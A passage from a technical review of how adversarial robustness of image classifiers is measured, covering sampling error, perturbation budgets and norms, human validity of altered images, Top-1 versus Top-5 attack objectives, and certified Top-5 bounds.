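Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if images from the same class are no more alike in their results than any others, and 1 if they always share the same result. With m images per class, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

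1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the average robust accuracy is 50%, and class accuracies vary around it with a standard deviation of 16 points. Then ρ is 0.16²/0.25, or about 0.1. With five images per class the factor is 1.4, so the 500 images are worth about 357 independent ones, and the margin grows from 4.4 to 5.2 points. If the standard deviation were 22 points, ρ would be about 0.2, and the images would be worth about 278. If ρ were 1, its maximum, they would be worth only 100.

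This penalty applies only when generalising from the 100 classes to all 1,000. For results on those 100 classes alone, using the same number of images from each shrinks the margin slightly, to 4.2 points when ρ is 0.1. The same is true of a sample with five images from each of the 1,000 classes. The calculation also assumes that the 100 classes are a random sample of the 1,000. If they are just the first 100 on the list, no formula can estimate how far they differ from the rest.

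In practice, a researcher can get a standard error that accounts for the clustering without estimating ρ. They can calculate the accuracy for each class, take the standard deviation of those 100 accuracies and divide it by 10, the square root of the number of classes.

### Ten thousand random samples

To measure sampling variation, Ozbulak and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random from their filtered set of 19,025, recorded how often adversarial images made on one network fooled another (the transfer rate), and repeated this 10,000 times. They reported that the highest and lowest transfer rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points, and concluded that random sampling alone could produce conflicting results.

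Chance alone would produce nearly the same range. With a transfer rate near 50%, the standard error for 1,000 images out of 19,025 is 1.54 percentage points. The highest and lowest of 10,000 normally distributed results are on average 7.7 standard errors apart, or about 12 points. But two researchers who each drew one sample would get results within 4.3 points of each other 95% of the time.

Fragile images cannot increase the variation in a transfer rate. Each image either transfers or doesn't, and if the probability of transfer is p, the variance of that yes-or-no result is p(1 − p) however the fragile images are distributed.

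The supplementary tables in the same study allow a closer check. The last column here is the range that chance would produce on average in 10,000 draws:

| Adversarial images | Average transfer rate | Lowest to highest | Range | Range expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to SqueezeNet, PGD | 47.8% | 41.2–54.8% | 13.6 | 11.8 |
| ViT-B to ViT-L, PGD | 44.7% | 38.7–51.2% | 12.5 | 11.8 |
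| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, PGD | 29.4% | 23.9–35.2% | 11.3 | 10.8 |
| ViT-L to AlexNet, Carlini–Wagner | 12.5% | 6.1–18.2% | 12.1 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, momentum PGD | 68.6% | 64.2–72.3% | 8.1 | 11.0 |
| ViT-B to ViT-L, PGD, middle half of images by Q | 42.0% | 37.8–45.4% | 7.6 | 11.4 |

The PGD results on the full set are close to what random draws would produce, although the widest range is 13.6 points rather than 12.5. In the last three rows, one range is much too wide for random draws and two are much too narrow, so either the procedure differed from the description or the tables contain errors.

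The last row matters most because Ozbulak and colleagues offer it as evidence for filtering. They removed the quarter of images with the lowest Q (the ratio of the second-highest probability to the highest) and the quarter with the highest Q, and the range fell from 12.5 to 7.6 points. But filtering can reduce the sampling error of a percentage only by moving the average away from 50%, and moving it from 44.7% to 42.0% has almost no effect. Samples of 1,000 from the filtered set should still vary by more than 11 points. Filtering could well stabilise the average perturbation size, which also varied less, because size is not a yes-or-no result and a few extreme images can strongly affect the average.

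### Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L on two sets of images

Two recent papers report quite different scores for the robust models Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracies on 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set. The figures come from ARES, the project behind *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which benchmarked 55 ImageNet models. Reznik and colleagues confirmed the figures on the same images. Xie and colleagues tested both models with the same perturbation budget of 4/255 and got lower scores throughout.

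| Model and test | Reznik and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, clean | 79.7% | 78.18% | 1.5 points | 1.2 |
| Swin-L, 100-step PGD | 63.9% | 59.47% | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Swin-L, AutoAttack | 62.3% | 57.26% | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L, clean | 78.8% | 77.48% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L, 100-step PGD | 61.7% | 58.42% | 3.3 | 2.1 |
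| ConvNeXt-L, AutoAttack | 60.1% | 56.42% | 3.7 | 2.4 |

The weights are almost certainly identical. Both groups obtained the two models through RobustBench, and Xie and colleagues credit them to the ARES study.

Xie and colleagues don't state how many ImageNet images they used, but their results rule out 5,000. On 5,000 images, each image accounts for 0.02 points, so the second decimal would always be even, and their results include 57.97% and 76.79%. The results are consistent with 10,000 images or with all 50,000 validation images. The last column of the table assumes 50,000. With 10,000, the AutoAttack differences would be 3.1 and 2.2 standard errors instead of 3.3 and 2.4.

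Sampling error can easily explain the differences in clean accuracy. It is a less plausible explanation for Swin-L's AutoAttack result, since a gap of 3.3 standard errors should occur in only about one in 900 samples. The ConvNeXt-L result adds little evidence against chance, because both models were tested on the same 1,000 images and an easy sample would have raised both scores.

A difference in the AutoAttack settings can't be the main cause, because the gap is nearly as large under plain PGD. Preprocessing is a more plausible cause. In May 2022, the top two models in RobustBench's ranking of ImageNet models on corrupted images changed places after the maintainers removed an unnecessary resize and crop from the test. If Xie and colleagues resized or cropped the photographs differently, that could have lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

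Another result suggests that their processing had no serious fault. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested a smaller robust model, a ConvNeXt-T with a modified first stage, on a separate sample of 5,000 ImageNet images, five per class. Its robust accuracy was 48.1%, against 47.60% in the tests by Xie and colleagues. Wang's slightly weaker attack could explain a small part of that difference. The margin of error on 5,000 images is 1.4 points, so a processing fault that lowered this model's accuracy by four or five points would probably have shown up.

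The 1,000 images were therefore probably easier than average, and a small difference in processing may also have affected the score. Anyone with both sets of code could check by running Xie and colleagues' pipeline on those 1,000 images. A Swin-L score of about 62% would mean the sample was easy, while a score of about 57% would mean the processing must differ.

The gap between the two models varies much less between the papers than their scores do. Swin-L leads by 2.2 points in one paper and 0.8 in the other, while its score differs by 5.0 points. The 2.2-point lead is 22 of the 1,000 images, which would be significant under McNemar's test if the models' results differed on about 125 images or fewer. Comparing scores across the two papers could wrongly put ConvNeXt-L ahead, because its score from Reznik and colleagues is nearly three points higher than the Swin-L score from Xie and colleagues.

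### More images do not strengthen the attack

A margin of error accounts only for which images were chosen. A weak attack adds a second error, which always raises the score and doesn't shrink as the test set grows. In the New York exercise, 198 images survived PGD with a random start, giving a Wilson interval from 35% to 44%, but only three survived the targeted attack. Running the first attack on 50,000 images would have narrowed the interval to less than a point, but the score would still have been nearly 40 points too high.

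Wang's tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain both errors on a smaller scale. Each dataset has 10,000 tiny test images. To save computing time, Wang randomly picked 2,500 from each and used the same ones throughout. Wang also cut the number of attack steps from 100 to 40 and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, which Wang considered much less effective than the others. According to Wang, these settings leave some borderline images correctly classified and put the scores about 0.5% above those on the leaderboard.

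Xie and colleagues ran the full AutoAttack on two of the same models, which makes it possible to check that estimate:

| Model and dataset | Wang, shortened attack on 2,500 images | Xie and colleagues, full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 67.75% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.3% | 70.70% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 38.6% | 39.20% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 42.68% |

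One of Wang's scores is 0.6 points higher, one is 0.6 points lower, and two are almost the same. The shorter attack may still have been weaker, because the margin of sampling error for 2,500 of the 10,000 images is about 1.6 points, which could easily hide an upward shift of 0.5 points. The CIFAR-100 subset seems to have been a little harder than average, since both models also had lower clean accuracy on it than in the tests by Xie and colleagues.

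Wang's choice was a reasonable way to save computing time. Running each gradient attack on a quarter of the images with 40% of the steps takes about a tenth of the time. With all 100 steps, the same time would have covered only 1,000 images, giving a margin of 2.7 points at an accuracy of 70%. Narrowing the margin by more than a point is worth half a point of error from the attack, provided the error really is that small. An evaluator can check this against the leaderboard for well-studied models, but not for a new defence, where a weak attack could produce a much larger error.

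Wang argues that the shift doesn't affect comparisons between models, because all of them faced the same settings. This holds for the choice of images, which is the same for every model, but it holds for the shortened attack only if that attack misses about as many breakable images on one model as on the other. Even then, judging a small gain requires the results for individual images. Wang's modified classifier raised the robust accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-100 from 42.7% to 43.1%, which is about ten images out of 2,500. By McNemar's test, that gain is distinguishable from chance only if about 25 images or fewer withstood the attack on one version of the model but not the other.

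## How large should the perturbation budget be?

Robust accuracy is always measured at a particular perturbation budget, and changing the budget can affect the result more than changing the model. *Robustness (Python Library)* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) reports that one adversarially trained ImageNet network classified 33% of images correctly under attack with a budget of 4/255, 13% with 8/255 and 1% with 16/255.

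### Epsilon in pixel levels

An 8-bit image file stores each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most code divides these numbers by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each stored value by up to 8.

| Budget | On the 0-to-1 scale | Range for a stored value of 128 | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.0157 | 124 to 132 | ImageNet |
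| 0.02 (5.1/255) | 0.0200 | 123 to 133 | The New York exercise |
| 8/255 | 0.0314 | 120 to 136 | CIFAR-10 |
| 16/255 | 0.0627 | 112 to 144 | Earlier ImageNet defences, many transfer attacks |

Attack programs can change pixel values by fractions of a level, but saved images usually store whole levels. Rounding can therefore push a change over the budget. For example, some researchers write 0.031 in place of 8/255, which gives a limit of 7.9 levels, and a change of that size rounds to eight. Code that drops the fraction instead of rounding can make a larger error. With a budget of 5.1 levels, an attack may lower a value from 128 to 122.9, which is then stored as 122, a change of six levels. Rounding can also undo part of the attack, because a value that moved by 0.4 of a level returns to where it started. If the result is meant to apply to saved image files, the evaluator should round the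 altered images before classifying them and then measure the largest change again.

Clipping also reduces the usable budget. A pixel value of 254 can rise by only one level, so an attacker can make less change to a photograph with large areas of pure white or black.

### An epsilon on the wrong scale

The normalisation step for ImageNet networks divides each pixel value by a standard deviation, which is 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. If the attack adds 0.02 after this step, the original red value changes by only 0.02 × 0.229, or 0.0046, which is 1.2 levels instead of the intended 5.1. Green and blue change by 1.1 levels.

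To apply the intended budget of 0.02 to normalised images, the programmer has to divide it by each colour channel's standard deviation, which gives 0.087 for red and 0.089 for green and blue. Making normalisation the first layer of the network is safer, because the attack then works on the 0-to-1 scale throughout.

The mistake is easy to miss with a standard model, which fails under either budget. *Tutorial 10* applied its 0.02 to normalised values, and a single FGSM step still reduced ResNet-34 to 6.4%, so the wrong scale can't explain why one New York write-up reported 43.2% under FGSM. With an adversarially trained model, the mistake would change the result a lot. Interpolating linearly between the published results for the network at the start of this section gives an accuracy of about 28% at 5.1 levels and 54% at 1.15.

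Clipping on the wrong scale has the opposite effect. If the code clips normalised red values to the range from 0 to 1, every original value below 0.485 rises to 0.485 and every value above 0.714 falls to 0.714. A black pixel's red value rises by 124 levels, and the attack looks far stronger than it is. Measuring the largest difference between the original and altered images on the 0-to-255 scale reveals both errors.

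### Where the usual values came from

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, credits Mądry and colleagues with making 8/255 the standard for CIFAR-10. Defences did not all use the same budget at first. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* lists some earlier CIFAR-10 defences built for 2/255 and others for 8/255, and three ImageNet defences built for 16/255. RobustBench now uses 4/255 for ImageNet.

None of these values seems to come from an experiment on human perception. Researchers usually justify a limit by saying it keeps the altered image visually indistinguishable from the original, but this is an assumption, and it doesn't explain why the limit should be eight levels and not five or twelve. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) wrote that they knew of no published reasons for the standard thresholds. Of the 22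 robustness papers they examined from three recent conferences, 12 reported results for only one threshold.

There are two practical reasons to use a smaller budget on ImageNet. A 224-by-224 image has 49 times as many pixel values as a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image, so an attacker can combine many more small changes. A budget is also useless for ranking models if they all score close to zero under attack. At 16/255, the two adversarially trained networks that Engstrom and colleagues tested scored 1.4% and 4.8%.

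Risse and colleagues suggest basing the budget on the dataset. They measured the distance between the two closest images from different classes, defined as the largest difference in any single pixel value. This distance was 0.88 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. They argue that once the budget reaches this distance, any classifier must trade accuracy against robustness.

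The conflict starts at half the distance between two images with different labels. If they differ by 0.27, the picture midway between them is within 0.135 of both, and whatever label the classifier gives it will be wrong for one of them. The limit is therefore about 34/255 for CIFAR-10 and only 9/255 for the traffic signs, so robustness at the usual CIFAR-10 budget would be close to impossible for some of the signs. The true limit may be even lower, since the closest photograph of another class in a dataset is unlikely to be the closest possible picture of that class.

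### Accuracy at every budget

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed replacing the single budget with a curve of the result against epsilon. The results from Engstrom and colleagues give four points on such a curve for each of three networks. Where they list two values for the same test, the table gives the lower one.

| Budget | Standard model | Trained against 4/255 | Trained against 8/255 |
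|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 76.13% | 62.42% | 47.91% |
| 4/255 | 0.03% | 33.38% | 33.03% |
| 8/255 | 0.01% | 12.73% | 19.52% |
| 16/255 | 0.01% | 1.37% | 4.82% |

The standard model's curve falls almost straight down and reaches zero by 4/255, so a test at that budget or above can't distinguish it from a slightly more robust standard model. The other two networks lose accuracy gradually, and their curves cross at about 4.2/255. A researcher who tested only at 4/255 would call them equal, but the network trained against 4/255 leads by 14.5 percentage points without an attack and trails by almost seven at 8/255.

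To see why curves cross, let d be the smallest change that makes a model misclassify a given image, with d = 0 if the model already gets it wrong. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images for which d is greater than ε. Suppose that, on five images, d is 0, 5, 5, 5 and 5 levels for model A and 0, 0, 2, 10 and 10 for model B. At 4/255, A scores 80% and B 40%. At 8/255, A scores 0% and B still scores 40%. Model B gets more of the unperturbed images wrong, but it is much harder to fool on two of the three it gets right. Training against a larger budget seems to make the ImageNet networks more like model B.

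Risse and colleagues found several cases where the ranking of small CIFAR-10 networks reversed as the perturbation budget changed. Of four robust training methods, ordinary adversarial training had the lowest error at 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%). They also proved that testing at a few more budgets can't rule out such reversals in general. For any two finite lists of budgets with no values in common, one can construct data and two classifiers so that the first has lower error than the second at every budget on one list and higher error at every budget on the other.

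Rankings also change with the budget among larger and newer models. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models at ten budgets each. Under the L-infinity norm, every ImageNet model moved by at least two places. However, only one pair of models changed order under that norm beyond the standard budget, so most of the movement apparently came at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy counts for more.

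### Computing and summarising the curve

An attack such as PGD runs at a fixed budget, so drawing the curve of accuracy against budget directly means running the attack again for every point. A binary search on each image is faster. If PGD succeeds at 16 levels, the evaluator tries 8. If that fails, the evaluator tries 12, and each further attempt halves the remaining range. The search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. This is often false for FGSM, which takes a single step of the full size and can overshoot. Dong, Fu and colleagues therefore scanned a series of budgets for FGSM before starting the binary search (*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, appendix).

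A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest successful change to each image. It shrinks the allowed change after each success and expands it after each failure. One run per image gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget, since the evaluator only has to count the images for which the smallest change found exceeds each budget. That change is never smaller than the true minimum, so the measured curve can be too high but not too low.

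As the budget grows, accuracy must eventually fall to the level of guessing. Carlini and colleagues point out that with an epsilon of 0.5, the attacker can turn every photograph into the same grey image. The classifier must then give them all the same label, so on a balanced set of 1,000 classes it can be right at most 0.1% of the time. If the curve levels off above that, the attack is failing and the measured accuracy overstates the model's robustness.

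Some researchers report the mean or median distance instead of an accuracy. The mean is the area under the curve, which is about 3.4 levels for the network trained against 4/255 and 3.6 for the one trained against 8/255 if the points in the table are joined with straight lines. The medians are in the opposite order, at 1.7 levels and zero, because the second network misclassifies more than half of the images without any attack. If the evaluator counts only the images that each network initially gets right, the medians become 4.4 and 6.7 levels, and the second network is ahead again. A reported distance is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers explain how they counted the initial mistakes.

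Scionis and colleagues use the area to rank models without choosing a budget. Their Defense Optimality Index divides a model's area by that of an imaginary model that matches the best tested model on every image, so the index depends on which models are compared. It also gives a gain in robustness the same weight at a large budget as at a small one, so a reader who cares mainly about small perturbations still needs the curve.

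### Other norms

The L-infinity norm is only one way to measure a change. If an attacker changes only two pixel values, by 0.3 and 0.4, the L-infinity size is the larger change, 0.4. The L2 size is the straight-line distance, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The L1 size is the sum, 0.7, and the L0 size is the number of changed values, 2.

Each norm has its own conventional budgets. On CIFAR-10, the L2 budget is usually 0.5. An attacker can use all of it on one pixel value or spread it over all 3,072 values, changing each by about 2.3 levels. An L1 budget of 12 lets an attacker turn 12 values from black to white or change every value by one level.

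Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack under all three limits on the same models. These are the robust accuracies of three CIFAR-10 models, each trained against a different norm:

| Model's training | L1, budget 12 | L2, budget 0.5 | L-infinity, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against L1 attacks | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Against L2 attacks | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| Against L-infinity attacks | 9.1% | 64.2% | 66.5% |

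The L-infinity model has the best score in the last column and by far the worst in the first. It learned to withstand small changes across the whole image, but an L1 attacker can make large changes to a few pixels. A high score under one norm is therefore weak evidence of robustness in general.

The conventional budgets also differ in severity. One ImageNet model in the same study kept 29.5% accuracy under an L-infinity limit of 4/255 but only 1.4% under an L2 limit of 3.0. Spread evenly, that L2 budget would change each pixel value by only 2/255, but the attacker can concentrate it on the pixels the model is most sensitive to.

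All of these norms compare images pixel by pixel, so shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance even though the picture looks the same. *RobustBench* mentions alternatives that researchers are developing to match human perception better, including limits on spatial distortions and colour changes.

### Is 8/255 too strong to be realistic?

Lorenz and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong. They report that simple algorithms and human observers can almost perfectly detect the images that AutoAttack alters at this budget, while other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. They add that results on small images, such as those in CIFAR-10, do not carry over well to larger ones, where gradient-based attacks appear even easier to detect.

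This is a good objection if the test is supposed to imitate someone who has to go unnoticed. But AutoAttack makes no effort to avoid detection, so its images can't show how well a detector would work against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker looks for an image that fools the classifier and also gets past the detector. If the detector computes a suspicion score D(x′) with a usable gradient, the attacker can run PGD on a combined objective:

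L(θ, x′, y) − λD(x′)

The first term is the usual classification loss, and λ sets how much weight the attack gives to evading the detector. The evaluator counts the attack as successful only if the classifier is wrong and the detector does not flag the input.

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing a defence only against attackers who don't know about it. An earlier paper by Carlini and Wagner did consider such attackers, but only to show that some defences failed even against them. Carlini and Wagner now regret not making that clear and ask others not to cite the paper to justify such tests. A detector can also raise false alarms. If it flags 1% of ordinary images and one image in 10,000 is an attack, about 99% of its alarms will be false.

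The attacker may also be able to avoid detection by making smaller changes. Against a standard model, smaller changes work almost as well, because 4/255 is already enough to cause errors on nearly every ImageNet photograph. They work less well against the network trained at 4/255, whose accuracy would rise from 13% to 33% if a detector forced the attacker down from 8/255 to 4/255. Detection could therefore help a model that is already fairly robust, although only a test with an attacker who knows about the detector could show how much.

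Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that fails under norm limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. This holds as long as the real attacker has at least as much freedom as the attacker in the test. An attacker who can submit any picture has more freedom, but one who has to get past a detector or a human moderator may have less. In that case, a failure at 8/255 doesn't prove that smaller or better-hidden changes would work. The argument is strongest at small budgets.

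Hiding the perturbation also matters less for some purposes than for others. Carlini and colleagues, for example, give comparing machines with people as one reason to study robustness. For that comparison, the perturbation can be visible as long as a person can still recognize what the image shows.

### What people see at 8/255

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can still classify images after an adversarial attack. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, their best CIFAR-10 model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled those altered images, marking each answer as high or low confidence, and then labelled the clean versions. GPT-4 also labelled the altered images.

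The researchers assumed that people would correctly label the other 7,371 images, which the model had got right. On that assumption, average human accuracy on the full set was 90.46%, so the three people correctly labelled an average of about 64% of the 2,629 difficult images.

The three people would have made some of these mistakes without the attack. Their average accuracy on the clean versions was 25% higher. If that means percentage points, they mislabelled about 11% of the clean versions, many of which are presumably hard to make out at 32 by 32 pixels. The attack would then have lowered human accuracy on the full set by about 6.6 points, from 97% to 90%, whereas the model's accuracy fell by 20 points, from 93.68% to 73.71%. This comparison favours the people, because the attack was designed to fool the model.

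Bartoldson and colleagues called an altered image valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the model. The attack had apparently made these images look like another class, so it is hard to call the model's answer a mistake.

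The sample was only three colleagues who knew the purpose of the study, so the exact percentages could easily change with other people. The finding still casts serious doubt on the usual assumption that a change of eight levels leaves the true label intact. It also shows that the distance between photographs in a dataset is a poor guide to a safe budget, because by that measure CIFAR-10 labels should have been safe up to about 34/255.

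The share of invalid images probably depends on the model under attack as well as the budget. In their review of earlier experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues report that images made to fool standard networks misled people only when they had limited time to look. Images made to fool robust networks misled people more easily, and extra time did not always help. A robust network ignores much of the faint noise that fools a standard one, so the attacker has to change features that people also use. A budget suitable for testing a standard model may therefore be too large for testing a very robust one.

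Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%, because the removed images are mostly ones that people got wrong. But they identified these images by attacking one model. An attack on another model would alter the same photographs differently, and might leave some of them recognisable while making others unrecognisable. A fairer test would have people check the altered images separately for each model, which would be far more work than running AutoAttack.

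## What do drops in Top-1 and Top-5 accuracy measure?

An attacked image counts as a Top-1 error when at least one wrong class outscores the true class, and as a Top-5 error when at least five do. Most attacks are designed to cause Top-1 errors, so the Top-5 accuracy reported for them often depends more on the attack than on the classifier.

### The two conditions in logits

Let z_y be the logit of the true class, and let w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on be the logits of the wrong classes from highest to lowest. Two margins then decide the result:

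m₁ = w₁ − z_y (Top-1 fails when this is above zero)

m₅ = w₅ − z_y (Top-5 fails when this is above zero)

The table gives the logits of an invented seven-class classifier for a clean photograph that belongs to class A and for two altered versions of it within the budget.

| | Clean | First altered version | Second altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true class) | 9.0 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| B | 7.5 | 10.5 | 7.2 |
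| C | 6.8 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| D | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| E | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| F | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| G | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Rank of A | 1st | 3rd | 6th |
| m₁ | −1.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| m₅ | −4.6 | −1.9 | 0.9 |

On the clean photograph, an attacker has to close a gap of 1.5 points to break Top-1 and 4.6 points to break Top-5. Both altered versions break Top-1, but only the second breaks Top-5. The first is misclassified by a larger margin, with B four points ahead of A, but A still ranks third and so remains in the Top-5.

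Since w₅ can't exceed w₁, m₅ can't exceed m₁, and every Top-5 failure is also a Top-1 failure. If no permitted change to an image causes a Top-1 failure, none can cause a Top-5 failure. True robust Top-5 accuracy is therefore never below true robust Top-1 accuracy.

Measured Top-1 accuracy can be higher than Top-5 accuracy if the two values come from separate attacks. Suppose a Top-1 attack leaves 40% of the images correct and a Top-5 attack leaves 35%. Every image that the Top-5 attack broke is also a Top-1 failure, so robust Top-1 accuracy is at most 35% and the Top-1 attack was too weak.

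### The attack's objective and stopping rule

Gradient attacks usually maximise one of three losses. Cross-entropy is the negative log-probability from the first section, which in logits is −z_y plus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials. The margin loss is m₁. The third is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced for AutoAttack. It divides m₁ by the gap between the highest and third-highest of all the logits. The three losses disagree about which altered version is better for the attacker:

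| Loss | First altered version | Second altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 4.07 | 4.19 |
| DLR | 1.0 | 4.0 |

An attack that kept the image with the highest margin loss would return the first version, and the classifier would pass on Top-5. With either of the other losses, the attack would return the second version and the classifier would fail. The margin loss depends only on the true class and its strongest rival, so whether A is second or sixth doesn't affect it. Cross-entropy also grows when C, D and E rise. But once a single wrong class has nearly all the probability, cross-entropy is almost equal to the margin loss, so it doesn't guarantee a Top-5 failure either.

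The point at which the attack stops matters at least as much. If it stops at the first wrong label, the true class will usually be ranked second. *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) observes that DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest step across the nearest boundary between two classes, usually just swaps the classifier's first two choices.

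The New York exercise shows how much the attack affects Top-5. The gap between Top-5 and Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose true label ranks second to fifth, so the percentages from Nishanth2969 convert into counts of the 500 images:

| Attack | True label 1st | 2nd to 5th | 6th or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 91 | 29 |
| FGSM | 30 | 147 | 323 |
| FGSM repeated for 10 steps with momentum | 1 | 51 | 448 |
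| PGD towards the least likely class | 0 | 4 | 496 |
| Untargeted patch | 72 | 109 | 319 |
| Targeted patch | 39 | 2 | 459 |

Momentum FGSM and PGD are almost equally strong by Top-1 accuracy, since the network classifies one image correctly under momentum FGSM and none under PGD. But the true class stays in the top five for 52 images under momentum FGSM and only four under PGD. Both attacks were run on the same network with a budget of 0.02, so the difference comes from the attacks. PGD pulled each image towards the class the network had given the lowest probability, which probably also raised other unrelated classes above the true one.

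The two patch attacks changed only a 32-by-32-pixel square. The untargeted attack left the true label in second to fifth place on 109 images, and the targeted attack did so on two. The targeted attack also had a larger budget, so the choice of target may not explain the whole difference.

### Why AutoAttack gives only a loose bound on Top-5

AutoAttack measures Top-1 robustness. Croce and Hein define success as any change within the budget that gives a wrong class the highest score, and they count an image as broken if at least one of the four attacks succeeds. In the standard version of the public code, the attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that the classifier still gets right, so no later attack pushes the true class of a misclassified image further down the ranking.

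How far the true class has fallen depends on which attack caused the misclassification. The PGD variants run for 100 steps and can push an image well past the decision boundary. FAB searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Croce and Hein note that its images lie on the boundary or very close to it, so the true class is almost tied for first place.

Top-5 accuracy on the images AutoAttack produces is an upper bound on robust Top-5 accuracy, because each Top-5 failure is genuine. The bound may be far too high, because when the true class stays in the top five, some other change within the budget could have pushed it out.

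The bound has another weakness, because an attack of this kind skips images that the classifier already gets wrong. In the New York exercise, 91 of the 500 clean photographs had the true label in second to fifth place. A Top-1 attack that skipped them would leave all 91 correct for Top-5, so Top-5 accuracy could not fall below 18.2%, however fragile the network. Nishanth2969 measured 0.8%, so the attack used there must have altered those images too.

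### Attacking the top five directly

Measuring robust Top-5 accuracy properly requires an attack loss that matches the failure condition. The simplest is m₅ itself. PGD stays the same except that it maximises w₅ − z_y, finding the fifth-highest wrong class again at every step. This loss raises only one wrong class at a time, which may be slow when several are still below the true class.

Averaging the five highest wrong-class margins would raise all five together, but one large lead can then hide several failures. In the first altered version above, the margins are 4.0, 0.5, −0.3, −1.5 and −1.9. Their average is above zero although A is still in the top five. Capping each margin at zero solves this:

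L₅ = min(w₁ − z_y, 0) + min(w₂ − z_y, 0) + … + min(w₅ − z_y, 0)

The first altered version scores −3.7 and the second scores 0, the maximum. Apart from exact ties, the loss reaches 0 only when all five wrong classes rank above the true one.

Tursynbek and colleagues propose a geometric attack called kFool. DeepFool treats each boundary as a flat surface and steps towards the nearest one, which can move the image away from the others. For example, in an image with two pixel values, raising the first by one unit might cut class A's lead over B by 1 but increase its lead over C by 0.6, while raising the second by one unit cuts only the lead over C, by 0.8. Stepping directly towards the boundary with B changes only the first pixel, so it moves the image away from the boundary with C. kFool finds the direction that approaches each boundary fastest, scales these directions to the same length and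 adds them up. In this example, the directions are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), and their sum is (0.4, 0.8). A unit step in that direction cuts both leads by about 0.45.

Tursynbek and colleagues also used kFool to build a single perturbation that works on many photographs. It changed no pixel value by more than 10/255 and pushed the original class out of the VGG-16 network's top three predictions on most ImageNet photographs, including photographs not used to build it.

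Other attacks have harder goals for the top k labels. *GSBA^K* (2025) describes an attack that needs only the classifier's output probabilities and can try to replace all k labels with a chosen set. *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (Zhang and Wu, 2019) also requires the chosen labels to appear in a chosen order. With five labels, only one of the 120 possible orders counts as a success. Zhang and Wu tested this on two standard ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

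*Bandlimiting Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) tests a defence on images that already have the true label outside the top five, and reports a defence rate of over 97% against four attacks. It notes that these images are stronger than ordinary adversarial images but easier to defend against under the Top-5 criterion. Pushing the true label out of the top five is harder for the attacker than pushing it out of first place, but the defence only has to bring it back to fifth place, so its rate isn't comparable with a Top-1 defence rate.

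### Certified Top-5 accuracy

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) instead proved lower bounds in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*. Randomized smoothing adds fresh random noise to each of many copies of an image and counts the classifier's prediction on each copy as a vote. The smoothed classifier ranks the classes by their share of the votes, and a small change to the image can shift those shares by only a limited amount.

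Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, R the L2 size of the attacker's change, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The attacker can lower the true class's share from p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ), and can raise the combined share of a group of wrong classes from q to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + R/σ).

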